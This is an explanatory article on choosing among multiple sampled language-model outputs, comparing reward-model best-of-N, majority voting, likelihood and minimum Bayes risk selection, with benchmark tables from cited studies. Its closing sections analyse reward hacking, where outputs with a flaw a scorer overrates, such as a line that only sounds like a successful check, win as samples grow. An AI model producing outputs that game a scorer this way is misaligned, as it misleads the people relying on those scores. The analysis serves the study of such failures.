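# Why choosing the most typical output can beat choosing the highest-scored one

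## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write a reply, randomly drawing one small piece of text at a time. Because the draws are random, asking the same model the same question twice will usually produce two different replies, and sometimes two different answers. Developers use this variation by having the model reply to one request many times, then applying a rule to choose one reply.

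*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) names two popular rules for choosing among replies to a question with a definite final answer. One uses a second model, trained to judge quality, to score every reply, and picks the reply with the highest score. The other picks the answer that turns up most often. Scoring often does worse than counting, even though the judge looks at what each reply contains and counting ignores the reasoning. Counting is only one way to find the reply most typical of a model. Other rules compare the replies with each other or use the model's own probabilities.

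### Why the same question gets different answers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let $x$ stand for the request and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a reply of $T$ tokens. At each position the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the request and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole reply:

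$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This number is the reply's likelihood. It is tiny for all but the shortest texts, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Log-likelihoods are negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains why the probability of a text has to be computed indirectly. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list with a probability for each. The model instead computes next-token probabilities as needed, and multiplying them gives the probability of any particular text.

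Once the model has assigned a probability to every token, a separate step chooses one. Aboulalaâ likens this step to throwing a dart at a line on which each token has a piece proportional in length to its probability. A token with probability 0.45 may well have the longest piece, but the dart still misses it 55% of the time. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the chance of choosing it every time is $0.45^{10}$, or about one in 2,900. Each choice also affects what follows, because the model conditions every later token on it. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem that open with different words may therefore use different methods and reach different answers.

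Developers can change the token probabilities before the model samples from them. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, replaces each probability $p$ by $p^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from the less probable tokens to the more probable ones. As it approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token and writes the same reply every time, which is called greedy decoding. This need not produce the most probable whole text, since a less probable token now can lead to much more probable ones later. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least some share, such as 95%. Aboulalaâ reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface. Replies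 to the same prompt therefore normally vary.

Because a model's replies vary, sampling more of them raises the chance that at least one is correct. If a single reply is correct with probability $q$, then the chance that at least one of $N$ independent replies is correct is $1-(1-q)^N$. A model that gets a problem right one time in a hundred has a 99.3% chance of getting it right at least once in 500 attempts. The share of problems for which at least one of $N$ replies is correct is called coverage, or pass@N. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the software-repair tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts.

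In programming, automatic tests can identify an attempt that works, but most tasks have no such test. The same study found that without one, the usual selection methods, majority voting and reward models, stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. Coverage limits the accuracy any selector can achieve, and the accuracy of the chosen answers can be far below that limit.

### Six candidates and four rules

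Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question six times. Each output is a candidate, made up of some lines of working that end in a number. The figures are invented but not unusual.

| Candidate | Final answer | Reward | Log-likelihood | Tokens | Log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.62 | −41 | 100 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.70 | −38 | 100 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.66 | −44 | 110 | −0.40 |
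| 4 | 15 | 0.81 | −40 | 100 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.40 | −47 | 100 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.35 | −30 | 60 | −0.50 |

The rewards come from a reward model, a trained model $R$ that gives an output a number which ought to track its quality. Best-of-N samples $N$ candidates and returns the one with the highest reward. In the notation of Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, slightly adapted:

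$$\hat{y}_{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} R(x, y)$$

Candidate 4 has the highest reward, 0.81, so best-of-N returns its answer, 15. The reward model gave 0.40 to the other solution that ends in 15, which suggests that its scores depend on something besides the final answer, but best-of-N uses only the highest score. Rakhsha and colleagues note that best-of-N often comes close to perfect accuracy when the rewards are perfect. If they are imperfect, the highest score may belong to the candidate that the reward model overrates the most.

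Majority vote ignores the rewards. A small program $g$ reads the final answer off each candidate, and the rule returns the answer with the most votes:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{MV}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(y_i) = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here 12 gets three votes, 15 gets two and 9 gets one, so the vote selects 12. A plurality is enough, so 12 wins without a strict majority. One hybrid method adds up the rewards behind each answer, which gives 12 a total of 1.98 and 15 a total of 1.21. The result depends heavily on $g$. As *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) points out, a plain vote treats every surface form as a separate answer, so "0.5" and "1/2" split their support unless the program recognises them as equal.

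What the vote measures is the model's probability of reaching an answer by any route at all, which is the sum over every text that ends there:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, g(y) = a} p(y \mid x)$$

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of this distribution, meaning an estimate made from random draws. With only six draws, the estimate is rough. If the true probabilities of 12, 15 and 9 were one half, one third and one sixth, a vote among six candidates, with ties broken at random, would return 12 only about 63% of the time. With a hundred candidates, the figure is roughly 97%. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

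*Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) distinguishes coverage, which means that at least one sample is correct, from success by voting. Eventual coverage requires only that the correct answer have some positive probability, while voting succeeds in the long run only if the correct answer is the unique mode, the single most probable answer. The paper gives an example from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a path-counting problem whose answer is 294. In 25 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 12B produced 12 distinct answers, with 1225 the most common at 24% and the correct 294 at 20%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick produced only three, with 810 at 52% and 294 at 44%. A vote within either model would have chosen a wrong answer. Pooling the two sets of attempts put 294 ahead, at 32% against 28% for 810, because the models mostly favoured different mistakes.

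### Where self-consistency came from

Voting entered this literature under the name self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022). They started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead a model to write out its steps before its answer. The usual practice was to take one greedy solution. They instead sampled up to 40 solutions at random and chose the most common answer.

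Their reasoning was that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to one correct answer, whereas mistaken routes are less likely to end at the same place. This is an empirical hypothesis and can fail, as it did for both models on the grid problem, but it held up well on the benchmarks of the day. Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Leading models now solve nearly all problems of that kind, but another finding from the same paper is still useful. The larger the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, the more often that answer was right, so the level of agreement is a rough measure of how reliable the vote is.

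### Selecting by likelihood

A model's own probabilities offer a third way to choose, with no reward model and no counting. Likelihood selection returns the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{L}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \log p(y \mid x)$$

In the example this is candidate 6, with a log-likelihood of −30, and its answer is 9. No other candidate reaches that answer, and the reward model gave candidate 6 the lowest score. Candidate 6 wins because it is short. Every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so a text of 60 tokens has a large advantage over a text of 100. The gap of 8 in log-likelihood between candidates 6 and 2 makes candidate 6 about 3,000 times as probable under the model.

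A toy distribution from *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, shows how far this pull towards brevity can go. Its strings are built from two letters, and all strings of the same length are equally probable. There are $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$, so if that length has total probability $p_\ell$, each string has probability $p_\ell / 2^\ell$. The empty string is the only one of length 0, so it has all of $p_0$. It is therefore the most probable string if $p_\ell / p_0 < 2^\ell$ for every longer length. This means the empty string can be the most probable however large the most common length is. Researchers have found real translation systems whose most probable output is empty.

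The standard remedy divides by length:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{L/T}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{T_y} \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $T_y$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Now candidate 2 comes first at −0.38, and the answer is 12. Candidate 6 drops from first place to last. The correction has a slant of its own, since a long text padded with predictable phrases gains by it. It also leaves little to choose between the candidates. Wang and colleagues found that the length-normalised probabilities of PaLM's sampled solutions lay close together, and they concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct solutions and wrong ones. When they ranked the samples of a GPT-3 model by log-probability and kept the top one, accuracy did rise, though much less than it did with a vote over the same number of samples.

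### The vote as a case of minimum Bayes risk selection

Voting needs answers that can coincide. Two translations of a paragraph almost never match word for word, and neither do two summaries, so a count would give every candidate one vote. Minimum Bayes risk selection gets round this by asking how similar the candidates are. It takes a utility function $U(y, y')$, which measures the similarity of two outputs, and returns the candidate with the highest average:

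$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j)$$

The sum also includes each candidate's similarity to itself. As long as every text is equally similar to itself, this adds the same amount to every candidate's total and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

The name "minimum Bayes risk" (MBR) comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the ideal reply is itself a random draw from the model's distribution, a candidate's average similarity to many such draws estimates how close it will come to the ideal, and the rule picks the candidate with the lowest expected loss. This reasoning depends heavily on that assumption. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, mention that some researchers treat the model's distribution only as a weak proxy for the distribution of human replies, which would be the better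 one to average over.

Bertsch and colleagues also show that majority vote is an instance of this rule. Let the utility be exact match on the final answer, $U(y, y') = \mathbf{1}[g(y) = g(y')]$. The average becomes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(y) = g(y_j)]$$

which is simply the share of candidates that reach the same answer as $y$. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 each score 3/6, candidates 4 and 5 score 2/6, and candidate 6 scores 1/6. Maximising the average and counting votes are the same operation.

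If exact match instead applies to the whole text, including the working, each of the six candidates matches only itself, and all of them tie at 1/6. With enough samples, the rule would break the tie and return the single most probable text, because the share of samples that are exact copies of a text approaches that text's probability. But candidate 6 has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, so it would take about ten trillion more samples to expect one more copy of it. Aboulalaâ also objects to this utility on principle, because it gives a near miss no more credit than gibberish.

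Many graded utilities lie between these extremes, and the choice among them can change the winner. One such utility is closeness in value, by which 12 and 15 are three apart. The average distance to all six candidates is 1.5 for the answer 12, 2.5 for 15 and 3.5 for 9, so 12 wins, as it does in the vote. But if five candidates had answered 10, 10, 14, 15 and 16, the vote would return 10 while closeness in value would return 14. Voting makes more sense for an exact sum, while closeness in value probably makes more sense for an estimate, such as a town's population.

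Best-of-N uses outside information from the reward model, so it does not reduce to a comparison between candidates in this way. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* that which approach is better depends on how good the generating model is relative to the reward model. In the example, the two approaches give different answers, and the table doesn't show whether 12 or 15 is correct.

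### What "typical" can mean

For selection, a typical output is one that lies close to where a model's samples concentrate. There are several ways to measure closeness, and they can conflict. Among the six candidates, the most frequent answer is 12, but the most probable text is candidate 6, whose answer is 9. The most central text is the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest, and which candidate that is depends on the utility function. Jinnai and colleagues identify this text with what statisticians call the medoid.

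The most probable text can be very unrepresentative, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row. Its probability is only $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so it will almost certainly never occur. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that the chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is approximately 97%.

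The thesis condenses the point into a formula. Let $A$ be some attribute of a text, such as the number of heads in a sequence or the final answer of a solution. In general,

$$\arg\max_{a} P(A(X) = a) \neq A\left(\arg\max_{y} P(X = y)\right)$$

The most probable value of the attribute can differ from its value in the most probable text. In the coin example, the first is 60 and the second is 100. Among the six candidates, they are 12 and 9.

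The coin example also shows that which text counts as "central" depends on the utility function. If utility is the number of positions at which two sequences agree, the all-heads sequence has the highest expected utility, with 60 matches on average against 52 for a sequence with 60 heads. If utility is instead how close the two sequences' totals of heads are, the best sequence has about 60 heads.

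Information theory uses "typical" more strictly. The typical set contains the sequences whose average negative log-probability per symbol is close to the source's entropy, which is the average of that quantity over all the sequences the source produces. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) works this out for the same coin. A typical sequence has an average probability of about 0.51 per flip, while all heads has 0.6 and falls outside the set. As sequences grow longer, the typical set holds nearly all of the probability, a result that *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states formally. Almost any random draw from a long enough process is therefore typical in this sense, so membership in the typical set does not help much in choosing among candidates.

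It is also not obvious that one should want a typical text. *Making the Most of your Model* gives one example where a typical text can be preferable and one where it is worse. In the first, each word of a four-word sentence is either one common word, with probability 10%, or one of 90 rare words, with probability 1% each. About 66% of sentences contain only rare words, yet the most probable sentence uses the common word every time. A novelist would find that sentence bland, but a writer of technical manuals might prefer it. In the second example, someone takes well-written texts and, with a small probability, adds a typing error to each sentence. A typical long text then contains several errors, while the most probable text contains none. Random samples contain errors at the usual rate, and the most central sample will generally contain some too, because every candidate does once the texts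 are long enough.

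## Majority voting against process reward models in mathematics

Most comparisons between voting and scoring use mathematics, because the problems usually have one final answer that a program can extract and check. Voting uses only that final answer. The scorer is often a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately, so a low score should mark the step where the solution goes wrong.

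### Eight solutions per problem

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report a case where the vote won. They belong to the team behind Qwen, the language models of the Chinese company Alibaba, and they were trying to build a good scorer, with the vote as a baseline. They drew eight solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then trained three process reward models of the same size. For a solution of $T$ steps with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$ between 0 and 1, the overall score was the product

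$$R(x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

One low-scoring step therefore gives the whole solution a low score, and long solutions tend to score lower because each step scored below 1 reduces the total. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty multiply to 0.36.

The three scorers learned from different labels. One used human judgements of individual steps, and the other two used automatic labels. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

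| Benchmark | Vote | Human labels | Automatic, yes/no | Automatic, graded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 98.1 |
| MATH | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 92.0 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 49.3 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 59.6 |
| College Math | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
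| MMLU STEM | 73.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 90.5 |
| Average | 66.2 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 |

The vote had the best average. It beat the scorers by 1.1 to 4.1 points on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, and by 2.2 to 3.4 points on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. On College Math the four methods scored within half a point of each other, and on GSM8K all three scorers were very slightly ahead.

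Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so a gap of 4.1 points is 11 problems. A cautious reading is that the scorers added nothing to a simple count. They had room to do better, because on average, in 8.5% of problems, at least one of the eight solutions was correct but the vote returned a wrong answer.

### What the step labels measure

The human labels came from PRM800K, a public collection of solutions in which people marked the steps as right or wrong. Such labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate them. Zhang and colleagues took about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each and split them into steps. A model then completed the solution eight times from each step. The yes/no label counts a step as correct if at least one completion reaches the known answer. The graded label is the share of completions that reach it.

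Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but completions recover from it 20% of the time. At least one of eight completions will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%, so the step will usually be labeled "correct". Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 10% of completions succeed. All eight will fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the step will be labeled "wrong". Requiring more successes would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. When the team tried this, the scorers became worse at both choosing answers and locating errors.

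The noise shows up on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which experts marked the first error. On the benchmark's combined measure of finding errors and accepting sound solutions, the scorer trained on human labels reached 56.5, and both scorers trained on automatic labels reached 40.2. Yet the yes/no scorer performed best of the three in best-of-eight selection, even though it was much worse than the human-label scorer at finding errors.

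The authors explain the vote's lead by pointing out that best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer. When they checked solutions with correct answers by hand, a substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share rose with the difficulty of the problems. A good process reward model should give such a solution a low score, so best-of-N may pass over a correct answer and get the problem wrong. The vote avoids this because it counts only final answers, which are what the benchmark grades. It is unclear how much of the lead this accounts for.

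The product rule may also have lowered the performance of the two scorers with automatic labels. If each step's score already estimates the chance of finishing correctly, multiplying the scores counts that chance repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues report that using only the last step's score works better for such models. In their appendix, however, three scorers from other groups with the same kind of labels averaged slightly lower with the last score than with the product.

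### Stronger scorers and stronger generators

The team then filtered its training data using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each solution step by step. The team kept only the solutions for which this check and the completions gave the same error location. In a trial on 860,000 solutions, about 40% were kept. Scorers trained on the filtered data did beat majority voting. On the same seven benchmarks, with the same generator, the new 7B scorer averaged 67.6% and beat the vote on every benchmark. A 72B scorer averaged 69.3%.

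The first result therefore applied to those three scorers, not to process reward models in general, but it was not unusual. The paper also tested seven process reward models from other groups, which averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, all below the vote's 66.2%. In the wider literature, however, selection by process reward models typically beats voting, according to the 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Many of those studies introduce the scorer they test and probably show it in favourable conditions. The Qwen comparison also favours its scorers, which learned from solutions by Qwen models and then judged solutions by Qwen models. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that scorers lose accuracy when solutions differ in style from their training data.

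A scorer's advantage also depends on the generator. The Qwen paper reports results for three generators on the same benchmarks, again with eight solutions each. The outcome reward model in the table gives one score to a whole solution.

| Generator | Vote | 7B process model | 72B process model | 72B outcome model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | not given | not given | 66.5 | 72.8 |
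| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 70.2 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 77.5 |

The same outcome model beat the majority vote by 4.0 points with the weakest generator, 2.7 with the next and 0.6 with the strongest. Better generators leave less to gain, but that explains only part of the decline. The gap between the vote and coverage shrank only from 10.3 points to 7.3, while the share of that gap the outcome model closed fell from 39% to 8%. The small process model also fell behind the vote again with the 72B generator. A strong model's wrong solutions are presumably harder to tell from its correct ones.

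The effect of the number of samples is less clear. The team repeated the test with 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on a partly different set of six benchmarks. The vote averaged 56.3%, the 7B process model 56.1%, the 72B process model 59.2% and the outcome model 60.5%. The near tie between the vote and the 7B process model is somewhat misleading, because the 7B model was ahead on four of the six benchmarks. Its average was lower because it trailed by ten points on AMC23, a difference of four problems out of 40. Coverage was 76.3%, far above every method's score.

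### Reasoning models

All these generators write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long working before they answer, are now more common for hard problems. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on several reasoning models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, both trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tests were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). For both models, almost every other method, including best-of-N and repeated revision, did worse than majority vote. But in best-of-N, the model that wrote the solutions also scored them, so the result is weak evidence about separately trained reward models.

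Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested both kinds of scorer on the same 12 candidates per problem from Qwen3-235B.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Generator scoring itself | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen process model, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen process model, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
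| ThinkPRM, 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| AceMath outcome model, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Self-scoring never beat the vote. The two Qwen process models, which had beaten the vote on solutions from a 7B generator, fell behind it here on MATH-500 and GPQA. On AIME 2024 the large scorers won by clear percentage margins, but the test has only 30 problems, so their leads were four and six problems. The GPQA results should also carry little weight. Guessing would score 25% and the vote scored 33.3%, so the candidates were probably poor. A vote across four different models, which Liu proposes as an alternative, matched or beat every selector in the table on all four tests.

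Qwen3-235B is the largest generator in these comparisons, and the leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of it. The older benchmarks are too easy for such models to show which selection rule is better. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found this already at 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four reasoning models solved about 95% or 96% of MATH-500 with a single sample, which left only a couple of dozen problems on which selection rules could improve. A vote among eight samples added 1.1 points for these models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. In both groups, voting removed the same share of the remaining errors, about a quarter.

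Long reasoning causes a new problem for step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model on part of PRM800K and used it for best-of-N on MATH-500, averaging results over values of N from 8 to 128. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, accuracy rose from 65.8% for a single sample to 76.0%. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0%, so picking a sample at random would have been better.

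A likely reason is that reasoning models often make a mistake and later correct it. The people who labelled PRM800K stopped at the first error in each solution, so their labels contain no examples of a successful repair. Gan and colleagues therefore model repair explicitly. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, let $\alpha_t$ be the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning, and let $\beta_t$ be the chance that it repairs an earlier error. Then

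$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If an error has pushed $p$ down to 0.1, a step with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.8$ raises it to about 0.82. A product of step scores could never recover this way. The new scorer reached 63.3% on the DeepSeek model, but much of the improvement seems to come from its other training data, which recorded whether whole solutions were correct. A scorer trained on that kind of label alone reached 62.4%. The study does not include a majority vote for comparison.

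### Logic puzzles and answers that are hard to count

The best result for process reward models comes from logic, where a program can compute step labels instead of estimating them. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) built chains of deductions with a symbolic prover, inserted an error at a chosen step and used a program to check that the altered step was invalid, so they knew where the first error was. They then used their process reward model to choose among eight candidates from Qwen-2.5-7B on seven logic benchmarks. It averaged 61.5%, against 54.0% for majority voting, and did better on six of the seven.

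The paper also reports a win over the vote with Llama-3.1-8B, by 59.1% to 57.4%, but its figures are inconsistent. The vote was ahead on four of the seven benchmarks, and its seven printed scores average 60.9%, which would put it first overall. One of those scores, 72.0% on temporal reasoning, is higher than the 60.4% coverage printed for the same candidates, which is impossible because no selector can score above coverage. It is safer to rely on the Qwen result alone.

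Voting may be at a disadvantage on such tasks because many of them offer only two or three possible answers, so wrong answers have to coincide instead of scattering. Althoubi found that when Qwen3-8B ran with reasoning switched off, two wrong answers to the same problem agreed 38% of the time on MATH-500 and 65% of the time on GPQA Diamond. The number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because voting did well on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU STEM.

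Voting is less reliable when a correct answer can be written in many ways. In the puzzle Countdown, the solver combines given numbers into a formula that equals a target. Several formulas may be correct, which can split the vote among them. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that voting chose a wrong answer on 24.7% of Countdown problems, compared with 3.1% for a learned scorer. On GSM8K, where answers are single numbers, the scorer's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.5% against 75.4% for voting. When most candidates for a GSM8K problem were correct, voting chose a correct one 99.7% of the time and the scorer 92.7%, but the scorer made up for this on problems where correct candidates were in the minority. A plain vote cannot choose among written proofs, but a process reward model can still rank them by their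 steps.

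## What happens to the highest-scored answer as samples increase

Best-of-N has one setting, the number of candidates. An extra candidate can raise the highest score but never lower it, so the winning score climbs as the sample grows, though true quality may not. The Qwen experiment compared scorers with the vote at 8 and 64 candidates. Other experiments have used up to thousands, and in some of them accuracy rises and then falls, occasionally below that of a single sample. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

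The cause is a statistical effect called the winner's curse. When companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the highest bid tends to come from a company that has overestimated the field. Similarly, the candidate with the highest score probably has a scoring error in its favour. How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed.

### Errors that only weaken selection

A candidate's score can be modeled as $S = X + Z$, where $X$ is its true quality and $Z$ is the scoring error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 2.50.

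Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality behind such a score. With both means at zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality averages 1.25 and the other 1.25 of its score is error. A perfect scorer would have picked a candidate averaging 1.77, and a random pick would average 0. Selection is weaker with this kind of noise, but it still helps, and it helps more as samples increase. Among 1,000 candidates, the winner's true quality averages 2.29.

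A scoring error does no harm if it raises every candidate's score by the same amount, because the ranking, and therefore the choice, stays the same (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

### A flaw in one output out of a hundred

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs have a flaw that the scorer rates above everything else, such as a closing line that sounds like a successful check of the answer. Best-of-N returns a flawed output whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. In the table, flawed outputs have a true quality of −2, and the others follow the noise example above.

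| Candidates | Chance of returning a flawed output | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.69 |

Adding candidates helps up to about 11, because the gain from having more sound outputs to choose from outweighs the growing risk of picking a flawed one. At 64 candidates, best-of-N does slightly worse than a random pick, and at 256 it nearly always returns a flawed output.

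Flawed outputs that make up 1% of the samples have almost no effect on a vote. Even if they all gave the same answer, they would get two or three votes out of 256 on average, which matters only when the leading answers are nearly tied. Adding samples doesn't increase the flawed outputs' share.

### What happens at the top of the score range

The two examples differ in how good the highest-scoring outputs really are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into an exact formula. Rank all of a model's possible outputs by score and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that position. The expected true quality of the best-of-N choice is then

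$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ shifts the weight towards $u = 1$ as $N$ grows. At $N = 64$, 47% of the weight lies in the top 1% of scores, as the table shows. The usual tests of reward models average over all kinds of outputs, so a defect in the top 1% barely changes their results, even though it can determine what best-of-N returns.

$V$ can therefore fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse than lower-scoring ones. Where $Q$ falls determines how many samples it takes for the drop to matter. A drop in the top one-thousandth of scores has little effect until $N$ approaches 1,000, so a good result with 32 samples doesn't guarantee a good result with 1,000.

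Gui and colleagues also work out which errors make $Q$ fall, assuming that true quality has an upper and a lower limit. When the errors are independent of quality, best-of-N keeps improving if they are normally distributed and levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often. If the tails are heavier still, best-of-N eventually drops back to the level of a random pick, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. It can drop below that level if the errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones, even when they are normally distributed.

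For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that correct candidates have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The top score in a large group is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. The means matter most when $N$ is small and the standard deviations when it is large. If correct candidates score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The two top scores meet at about

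$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

$N^*$ is very sensitive to the reward model. When the means differ by 1, $N^*$ is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. Yano and colleagues use the formula to estimate only the rough scale of the best number of samples.

They checked the pattern on the data behind *Large Language Monkeys*, which contains 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Six recent reward models scored the responses. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, which is the condition for best-of-N to eventually decline. In the paper's plotted examples, coverage rose quickly with $N$, while best-of-N often improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse.

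### Early measurements

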